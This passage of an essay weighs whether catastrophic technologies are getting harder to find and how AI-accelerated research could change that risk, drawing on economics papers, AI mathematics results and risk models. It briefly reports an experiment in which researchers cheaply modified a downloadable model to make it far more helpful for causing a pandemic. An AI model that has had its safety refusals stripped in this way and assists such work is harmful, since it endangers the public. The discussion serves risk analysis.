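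The hopeful argument is stronger if some fish are warier than others. Suppose the poisonous fish is equally likely to be careless, with a 10 percent chance of biting each day, or wary, with a 0.1 percent chance. If nobody has caught it after 100 days, it is almost certainly wary, and the chance of catching it the next day has fallen from about 5 percent to 0.1 percent. But this holds only while people keep fishing in the same way, because a fish that avoids hooks may be easy to catch with a net.

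Research can get harder even if the good ideas aren't being used up. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) explains a model by Samuel Kortum in which each new idea is a random draw and people use only the best one so far. After K draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K. After 1,000 draws, it takes another 1,000 to have an even chance of a new record, and after 2,000, another 2,000. Progress slows because the standard to beat keeps rising, although good ideas are as common as ever. A weapon doesn't have to beat a record to be catastrophic, so if one draw in a million is a catastrophic technology, the chance of finding one on the next draw stays the same no matter how many draws came before.

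### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known measurements of rising research costs come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity roughly as

rate of improvement ÷ effective number of researchers

For decades, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many effective researchers as in the early 1970s. The effective number of researchers is the number that a field could hire if it spent its whole research budget on wages. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of more than 18, halving about once a decade on average.

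Crops show a similar pattern. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, reports that research on corn and soybean yields grew more than 20-fold counting only plant breeding and engineering, or 6-fold including work on things like pesticides and fertilizers, yet yields grew no faster. For cotton and wheat, however, steady research effort was enough for steady growth in yields for long periods.

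One objection is that researchers now also pursue other goals, such as drought resistance. Clancy calculates that this would explain the whole decline only if the share of corn research aimed at yields had fallen by 83 to 95 percent, and doubts that it fell that much.

A more important problem for the hopeful argument is that these figures measure percentage growth. A cook who invents one recipe a year adds 10 percent to a stock of ten recipes but only 1 percent to a stock of 100. Measured this way, the cook becomes a tenth as productive, although each recipe takes as much work as before. In Jones's equation, percentage productivity falls as ideas accumulate whenever φ is below 1, but fishing out occurs only when φ is below zero. If φ is 0.5 and the stock of ideas quadruples, each researcher finds twice as many new ideas a year, but the growth rate per researcher halves.

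Clancy replies that people are used to steady percentage growth, and that sustaining it takes more and more effort. This is a good answer to the question of how fast an economy can grow, but a catastrophe might require only one new recipe.

Ideas may also not be what has become scarce. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that average patents per unit of research input rose, while firms' growth, after allowing for growth in their patents, declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may just be harder to sell. Patents are a crude measure, since firms may be patenting smaller ideas than they used to. But if the difficulty is partly in selling ideas, it gives little protection against somebody who wants a weapon and doesn't need customers.

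### Are surprises getting rarer?

Fission is a reminder that a dangerous discovery can be one that almost nobody expected. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive, meaning that they were less likely to make earlier work obsolete. They gave each paper a score based on how later papers cite it:

score = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

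A paper's score is (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both and two cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4. The average score fell over several decades.

A paper with no references scores exactly 1 if anyone cites it, since B and R are both zero. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that almost a million papers in the data had this score, and that a software bug had left them off the published charts. Most of the scores of 1 they could check belonged to entries with no recorded references, but in samples of the original documents, 93 percent of the papers and 98 percent of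 the patents did have references. Removing the scores of 1 made the decline almost disappear for papers and shrink substantially for patents. On this account, the measured decline came mostly from improvements in the databases rather than changes in science.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that the critics' data were poor. A fifth of the critics' matched sample was not research, and it included 456 *For Dummies* guides and several children's books. When Park and colleagues limited the critics' dataset to entries with references, average disruptiveness still fell by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

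The decline is probably real, although its size depends on how researchers clean the data. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline, including some that use patent text or product similarity instead of citations. The three people who wrote the 2023 paper also helped to write this list, so it isn't independent. Exceptions to the decline include fetal surgery and AI research after 2014.

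Even so, people may still make about as many surprising discoveries each year as they did in the 1960s. One study on the list, which covers 41 million papers, found that the share of disruptive papers fell from nearly 50 percent in 1965 to under 20 percent in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Each surprising discovery now takes more research on average, but the danger depends on the discoveries that take the least research, and we can infer little about those from the average.

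### Discovery, first example and copies

A technology that is expensive to discover may not be expensive to use. The costs of learning that it is possible, building the first one that works, and making each copy can differ enormously.

| Technology | Discovery | First working example | Each later copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | A few chemists with a small laboratory (1938) | More than $20 billion | About $10 million, for a state with a weapons industry |
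| Reading a human genome | Small research groups in the 1970s | About $3 billion | Less than $1,000 |
| The AI-discovered attack on HAWK | About $100,000 | Computer time | Computer time |
| Mirror bacterium | The idea is already public | Perhaps $500 million or more (nobody has made one) | Almost nothing, since it would copy itself |

In the table, the first two costs don't predict the last one, although the hopeful argument depends on their doing so. Only the first group has to pay for a discovery. Jones points out that a second factory can produce a computer chip from the existing design without reinventing it, and quotes Thomas Jefferson, who in 1813 compared sharing an idea to lighting one candle from another.

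By Nielsen's figures, the Manhattan Project cost about as much as 2,000 later American bombs, though the real ratio is smaller because the later price leaves out factories and staff. Small groups still can't make a bomb, which supports the hopeful argument, but the obstacle is the fuel rather than the cost of the original invention.

The price of reading a genome fell by a factor of about three million in roughly twenty years, although the starting figure of $3 billion also covered other research. The price fell because researchers and companies invented new methods to meet demand from medicine and science. Using the old method more often could not have lowered it this much. Similarly, a technology that is too expensive for a small group today could become affordable through the work of people who have no interest in harming anyone.

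The need for skill can keep copies expensive even when the design is public. In Jones's example, a team of scientists has to learn a chip design before anyone can use it. Any number of people can have the design, but each scientist can work on only one project at a time, so every new user has to find or train a team. This protection is weakest for software, because a finished program can contain most of the skill needed to use it.

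An expensive discovery is safer in some ways, because it takes longer and the people who pay for it may notice the danger and keep the method secret. But this protection lasts only until the method leaks or somebody finds a cheaper one.

### New components make new pairs

The fishing pond is a poor analogy for invention if each invention makes new ones possible. Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper and ink with a wine press, and people could then combine the printing press with other things. The economist Martin Weitzman built a model of growth on this idea in *Recombinant Growth* (1998).

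With n components, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. If a recipe can use any number of them, there are 2ⁿ possible recipes, counting the empty one.

| Components | Possible pairs | New pairs from the latest component | Possible recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 19 | About 1 million |
| 40 | 780 | 39 | About 1 trillion |

Suppose one new component appears each year and researchers have time to test 20 pairs a year. Once there are more than 20 components, each new one adds more pairs than they can test, and a backlog builds up. Some of the untested pairs may be cheap and easy to make but still undiscovered because nobody has tried them. Weitzman similarly concludes that people's ability to turn new ideas into something usable ultimately limits growth more than their ability to generate them.

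Most combinations are useless. When another economist presented calculations like these, George Akerlof asked how many of the combinations were "like chicken ice cream". Patents give some idea of how much combining matters. In a study Jones cites, the share of US patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50 percent in the 1800s to more than 75 percent in recent decades. More than 80 percent of all the technologies in that study still appear in new patents. But Songyuan Teng, an economist who studies recombination, calls the evidence on how it affects growth thin.

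Computer worms show how an expensive technology can make a cheap and harmful one possible. Governments and companies spent decades and enormous sums building computers and the networks between them. Because these already existed in 1988, a single graduate student, Robert Morris, could write a program that spread through thousands of the computers within about a day.

Easy discoveries can keep appearing even if people always make the easiest available one first, because new components create new combinations to try. The hopeful argument that only expensive discoveries remain works only if new components arrive slowly enough for searchers to keep up with the combinations, and there is no good evidence that this is the case.

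### Old problems at low prices

Mathematics offers a direct test of whether long-unsolved problems take a lot of resources to solve. By 2026, experts had failed for decades to solve many of the best-known ones. AI systems then began to solve them in large numbers.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results from an unreleased model, with computer-checked proofs. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), all ten problems had been open for at least a decade. OpenAI says finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in computing, or $200 each. On 6 October the company released another 372 results.

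In November the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, the problem of finding the cheapest set of links, such as cables between towns, that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of links. Researchers had looked for such a method for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the main ideas came entirely from an AI model, and that Khanna, Putterman and Song checked, simplified and clarified them.

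People may have overlooked discoveries that were within their reach, or the discoveries may have been out of reach until a stronger searcher came along. The spanning-tree algorithm fits the first explanation fairly well, since three people could understand the method and even simplify it. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about which problems are hard even to solve approximately, fits the second better. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found that the proof relied on "a completely new bizarre code" (quoted in Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). At that time hardly anyone had understood any of the 372 results.

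It is also hard to tell how typical these successes are. The $2,000 doesn't include the cost of developing the model, the human work on the manuscripts or any failed attempts at other problems. If the model had tried 1,000 problems at $200 each and solved only ten, each solution would have cost $20,000. That would still be far less than a mathematician's salary for the years many people spent on such problems.

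Both explanations count against the hopeful argument. If people had overlooked easy solutions, then the easy discoveries don't all come first. If a stronger searcher made hard problems easy, then the difficulty of a discovery depends on who is looking, and one that is hard today may not be hard next year.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that no better method exists. The number of steps needed to multiply two square tables of numbers with n rows grows roughly as n^ω. The usual school method gives an exponent of 3, and in the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method with an exponent of about 2.81. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI proved in October that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, and in November that no lower exponent is. Nobody knows how to prove anything similar about catastrophic technologies, whose possible designs have no exact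 definition.

### Fields that need a laboratory

A mathematician can test an idea without materials or equipment, and a computer can check a finished proof. The 2026 results therefore apply most directly to software and codes, where researchers also get quick answers. They apply less directly to biology and engineering, where researchers have to grow or build things and wait to see what happens.

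How much a better thinker would save depends on how much of a discovery's cost is thinking. Suppose a discovery costs $1 million, with $200,000 spent on thinking and $800,000 on experiments. If the thinking became free, the discovery would still cost $800,000. If better ideas also made half of the experiments unnecessary, it would cost $400,000. That saving is useful but much smaller than the fall in the price of a proof.

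Even if discovery becomes cheaper, building the first working example might cost almost as much as before. By 1940 physicists in several countries understood that a fission bomb might be possible, but the United States still had to build enormous factories to make the fuel.

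## What changes when AI does the searching

Most of the limits so far come from trials that nature or people carried out. AI could weaken these limits by speeding up discovery, finding designs that people would not have found, and helping people with little skill use what others have found. One AI system might do all three, but each effect weakens different evidence.

| Effect of AI | Evidence it weakens | Evidence it leaves alone |
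|---|---|---|
| Speed | Limits per year, such as 3.4% a year for discovering an amplifier like fission | Limits per trial, such as 10⁻³⁹ per cell division |
| Reach | Natural records and the record of past inventions, because AI may search outside their coverage | Calculations about a particular reaction |
| Skill | The fact that no small group has devastated civilization, because few people had the skill to try | Limits on what is physically possible |

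AI searching weakens calculations about a particular reaction least, because air doesn't burn more easily when an AI designs the bomb. Natural records lose the most value as evidence, since AI can reach more conditions that they don't cover. If the chance that a new event falls outside a record's coverage rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the record's upper limit on the risk becomes a hundred times higher, however many harmless trials it contains.

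### The same risk in less time

If the next century's discoveries carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, spread evenly, the risk is about 0.1 percent a year. Using AI to make the same discoveries in a decade would raise the yearly risk to about 1 percent but leave the total at 10 percent. Likewise, a tenfold speed-up would raise the upper limit on the chance of discovering an amplifier like fission from 3.4 to 34 percent a year, although no single discovery would be riskier than before.

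The faster pace would still matter to people alive at the time. If it stayed ten times faster, someone with 50 years left to live would see 500 years' worth of discoveries instead of 50. Their chance of living to see a catastrophe would rise from about 5 percent to 41 percent.

The total also goes up if defences take a fixed time to build. Suppose a new system for monitoring disease would prevent 90 percent of these catastrophes but takes 20 years to set up. At the old pace, a fifth of the century's discoveries arrive before it is ready, so the total risk is

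2% + (8% × 0.1) = 2.8%

If all the discoveries are made within a decade, no working defence is in place for any of them, and the risk is the full 10 percent. If AI also cut the time to build the defence system to two years, the risk would fall back to 2.8 percent.

Faster discovery can also make people safer by shortening their exposure to dangers that already exist. Suppose nuclear arsenals carry a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe a year until somebody invents a way to make them harmless. The total risk is about 10 percent if that takes a century and about 1 percent if it takes a decade.

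### When faster progress lowers the total

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, built a model that covers both kinds of danger. Their catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss, which is much worse than Bostrom's threshold for devastation. In the simplest version, the risk per year, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. They call this state risk. The total is

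X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

where dA/dt is the speed of progress, and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X). Faster progress doesn't change the danger at any level of technology, but people spend less time there, so X falls.

This works only if X is finite, which requires the danger to fall towards zero quickly enough as technology advances. Otherwise a catastrophe is certain eventually, however fast technology advances. Stopping is the worst choice in this version, because people then stay forever at a level of technology that carries some risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

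The simple version gives no reason to expect the danger to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can give up some consumption for safety. As people get richer, they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them, so the government spends more on safety. The danger then rises before it falls. In one simulation with a 65 percent chance of long-term survival, jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

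An undiscovered black ball fits this version badly, because the danger comes from finding it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk and let the risk per year grow with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Because faster progress also shortens the period of risk, the total for a given set of discoveries is proportional to

(speed of progress)^(ζ − 1)

The table applies this to the century of discoveries with a 10 percent risk, and assumes that progress becomes ten times faster.

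| ζ | Risk per year is multiplied by about | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3% |
| 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 32 | 28% |
| 2 | 100 | 65% |

If ζ is 1, each discovery carries the same risk whatever else is going on. ζ would be higher if several dangerous discoveries at once overwhelmed the people responding to them. It could be lower if one protective system covered many discoveries. For example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that testing wastewater for new diseases can reduce the risk from many biological experiments at once, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Nobody has measured ζ for dangerous inventions.

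An easy catastrophic technology would bring both kinds of risk. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, the first danger is that somebody discovers the method. After that, anyone might use it in any year until a defence is in place. Faster research could shorten that period, but only if a defence is possible and people adopt it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which speed is fatal. The danger rises with technology, but safety measures improve only with calendar time, t, so that

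risk per year = A ÷ (1 + t)²

Long-run survival depends on whether technology outpaces the safety measures. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and nobody survives in the long run.

Their optimism about policy depends on governments responding well, but they cite an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that the actual response is far from optimal. Shulman and Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would cut the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. Governments aren't spending this money, though it is only about 0.06 percent of what the world will consume in the period.

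In the December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". This is a good argument against stopping all research, but a weaker one for speeding up the research most likely to produce a black ball, because the basic result assumes that every technology affecting the risk speeds up equally. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for a world run by AI that does nothing to reduce extinction risk. In that world, the danger grows with the economy, so faster growth makes extinction more likely in any given year.

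### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider it "more likely than not" that AI will speed up technological progress at least tenfold, producing a century's worth, or far more, in a decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while the research effort that AI could supply grows about 25-fold a year. AI's growth adds little to the total at first because it starts from a low level. Once AI contributes as much as people do, it accounts for nearly all further growth. They think AI is fairly likely to reach that point within a decade or two.

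Falling research productivity means that ten times as much progress needs far more than ten times as much research. They calculate that total effort would have to grow roughly 600-fold to 1,000-fold over the decade. In their conservative scenario, the computing power used to train AI stops growing and AI research effort grows only fivefold a year. Over ten years that is still

5¹⁰ ≈ 10 million

which is about 10,000 times more than they think is needed.

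Measured speed-ups are much smaller so far. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave people eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models on one task, so it doesn't show how much AI helps compared with working alone or how fast a whole field can move.

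MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster to show how such a speed-up would affect politics. The Manhattan Project would start three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

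If every process sped up equally, only the dates would change, but people would not think or negotiate ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to living through a century of normal technological change while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI advisers could help, but parliaments would still have to meet and people would still have to agree.

### Experiments, materials and factories

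The main objection is that laboratory work limits the speed of research as well as its cost. Let w be the share of a project's time that goes on physical steps nobody can shorten, and suppose AI makes the rest k times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/k)

If half the search time goes to steps other than thinking, even instant thinking only doubles the speed. A tenfold speed-up requires those steps to take less than 10 percent of the original time.

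MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress can be fast on average even if some fields are slow. There could be a century's worth of progress with none in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and simulation advanced fast enough. Better thinking would also reduce w, since AI could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and design the rest to reveal more. A shortage of laboratories would give people a strong reason to build more and automate them with robots. To allow for these delays, they raise the required growth in research effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which is still far below the growth they project.

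That last step is the weakest part of their case. The extra factor of ten is an assumption, and more thinking can't shorten a research task that takes a month however clever the researcher is. Their point about averages is better, but it means the century of progress might consist mostly of things people can do on a computer. Easy catastrophic technologies that depend on software would then arrive much sooner, while those that depend on biology might not.

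The need for factories is less of a safeguard against easy catastrophic technologies than against most others, because easy technologies by definition don't require a large industry. Slow manufacturing would therefore do little to delay their use, though slow experiments may still delay their discovery.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think that how fast society changes will depend more on people and organizations than on what AI can do (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They don't think these delays are permanent, and they ask how testing could become faster.

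Clinical trials and regulatory approval will probably delay new drugs even if AI finds them faster. But a group that wants to cause a pandemic needs neither, so these requirements may delay a vaccine more than the attack it is meant to counter.

### New ideas and old ones

How far AI can reach beyond human ideas is harder to measure than its speed. It has reached a long way beyond them in mathematics, as the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture showed. AI models have done worse in less tidy research.

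In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

Owen and Bye (2026) describe a more direct test of invention in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked AI models to find a new AI training method that would work as well as one people had recently discovered and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of that method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Kapoor and colleagues describe a separate test in which AI agents wrote research papers and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

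Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended tasks. Nobody can check a plan to devastate civilization the way a computer checks a proof, so AI's successes in mathematics probably overstate how well it would do at finding such a plan.

These weaknesses may not last. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65 percent in the October round of Epoch's tests. A month later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 82 percent.

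An AI that only combined existing ideas could still be dangerous, because many pairs of known technologies remain untested and it could work through them quickly. Nielsen points out that several moderately worrying discoveries can add up to something much worse, as happened in the history of nuclear weapons. This kind of AI could combine such discoveries too.

### Fewer skilled people needed

AI could increase the danger even if it never discovered anything. Suppose a dangerous method is already public, and take Bostrom's rough figure of one person in a million who would use it. If only 10,000 people have the skill to carry it out, and they are no more or less murderous than everyone else, the expected number of users is

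10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01

If AI guidance lets 100 million people carry out the method, the expected number who would use it to do harm is 100, even though the method and people's motives haven't changed. The long record of specialists who did no harm would therefore be a poor guide to what happens once specialists are no longer needed.

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone can modify a model that is free to download. Nielsen describes an experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group spent a few hundred dollars to make such a model far more helpful to someone seeking to cause a pandemic. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is one reason they want defences that don't depend on how the models behave.

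Advice can't supply materials, though. Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, said in a published interview that there was a very simple way to make a bomb. He didn't describe it, but at least two readers then produced plausible designs of their own. They would still have needed fissile material, and so would anyone who got Taylor's knowledge from an AI. AI weakens the protection most where skill is the only obstacle, as with harmful software that runs on ordinary computers. Biology is in between, because it takes laboratory work as well as knowledge.

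### What people expect

Nielsen thinks artificial superintelligence would very likely find recipes for ruin. He observes that humans, "a very slow-moving species", discovered every threat known so far, and superintelligence might find new ones ten or a hundred times faster. This is a good reason to expect faster discovery of whatever dangers exist, but a weaker reason to think that any of them is simple and cheap enough to be a recipe for ruin.

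Faster searching also makes it easier to defend Bostrom's more cautious position that nobody can reasonably be confident the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, because a few years of fast searching could uncover catastrophic technologies that centuries of slower searching missed.

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that new technology can also protect people from natural dangers and from earlier inventions, so slowing progress makes them less safe as well as less comfortable. Vaccines are one example, and the same consideration makes faster progress safer in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model. But this doesn't mean that each protection will arrive before the danger it is meant for.

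Kapoor and colleagues call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. It works even against some dangers that nobody has predicted. Nielsen also favours such defences. He notes that laboratory space designed to contain dangerous microbes costs only a small multiple of the price of property in San Francisco, about $1,000 per square foot. Protecting ordinary buildings against disease might therefore be affordable if the threat became serious enough.

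In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a 1 in 30 chance that human-made risks nobody has foreseen will cause an existential catastrophe within a century. He gave the same figure for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 6 for all risks together. Ord stressed that any of these could easily be three times too high or too low. They are judgements, and nobody could have calculated the figure for unforeseen risks from past events.

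Other forecasters have given much lower numbers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses an annual extinction risk of 0.00016 percent from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and 0.00385 percent from experts in the relevant fields. Over a century, these come to about 0.016 percent and 0.38 percent. They are not directly comparable with Ord's figure, which covers existential catastrophes, because these don't have to kill everyone. The experts' annual estimate is also about 24 times the superforecasters', although both groups were asked about the same thing.

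For some decisions this disagreement hardly matters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* examines whether to speed up science by a year if that also adds a year of exposure to dangerous technologies. Counting only the effect on extinction, the speedup is worthwhile if better science also lowers the annual risk by at least 2 percent of its existing level. This threshold is about the same under both groups' forecasts, because a higher risk makes the extra year more dangerous and the reduction more valuable. The paper assumes that speeding up science would lower the risk by only about 0.26 percent, so on this measure alone the speedup would not be worthwhile.
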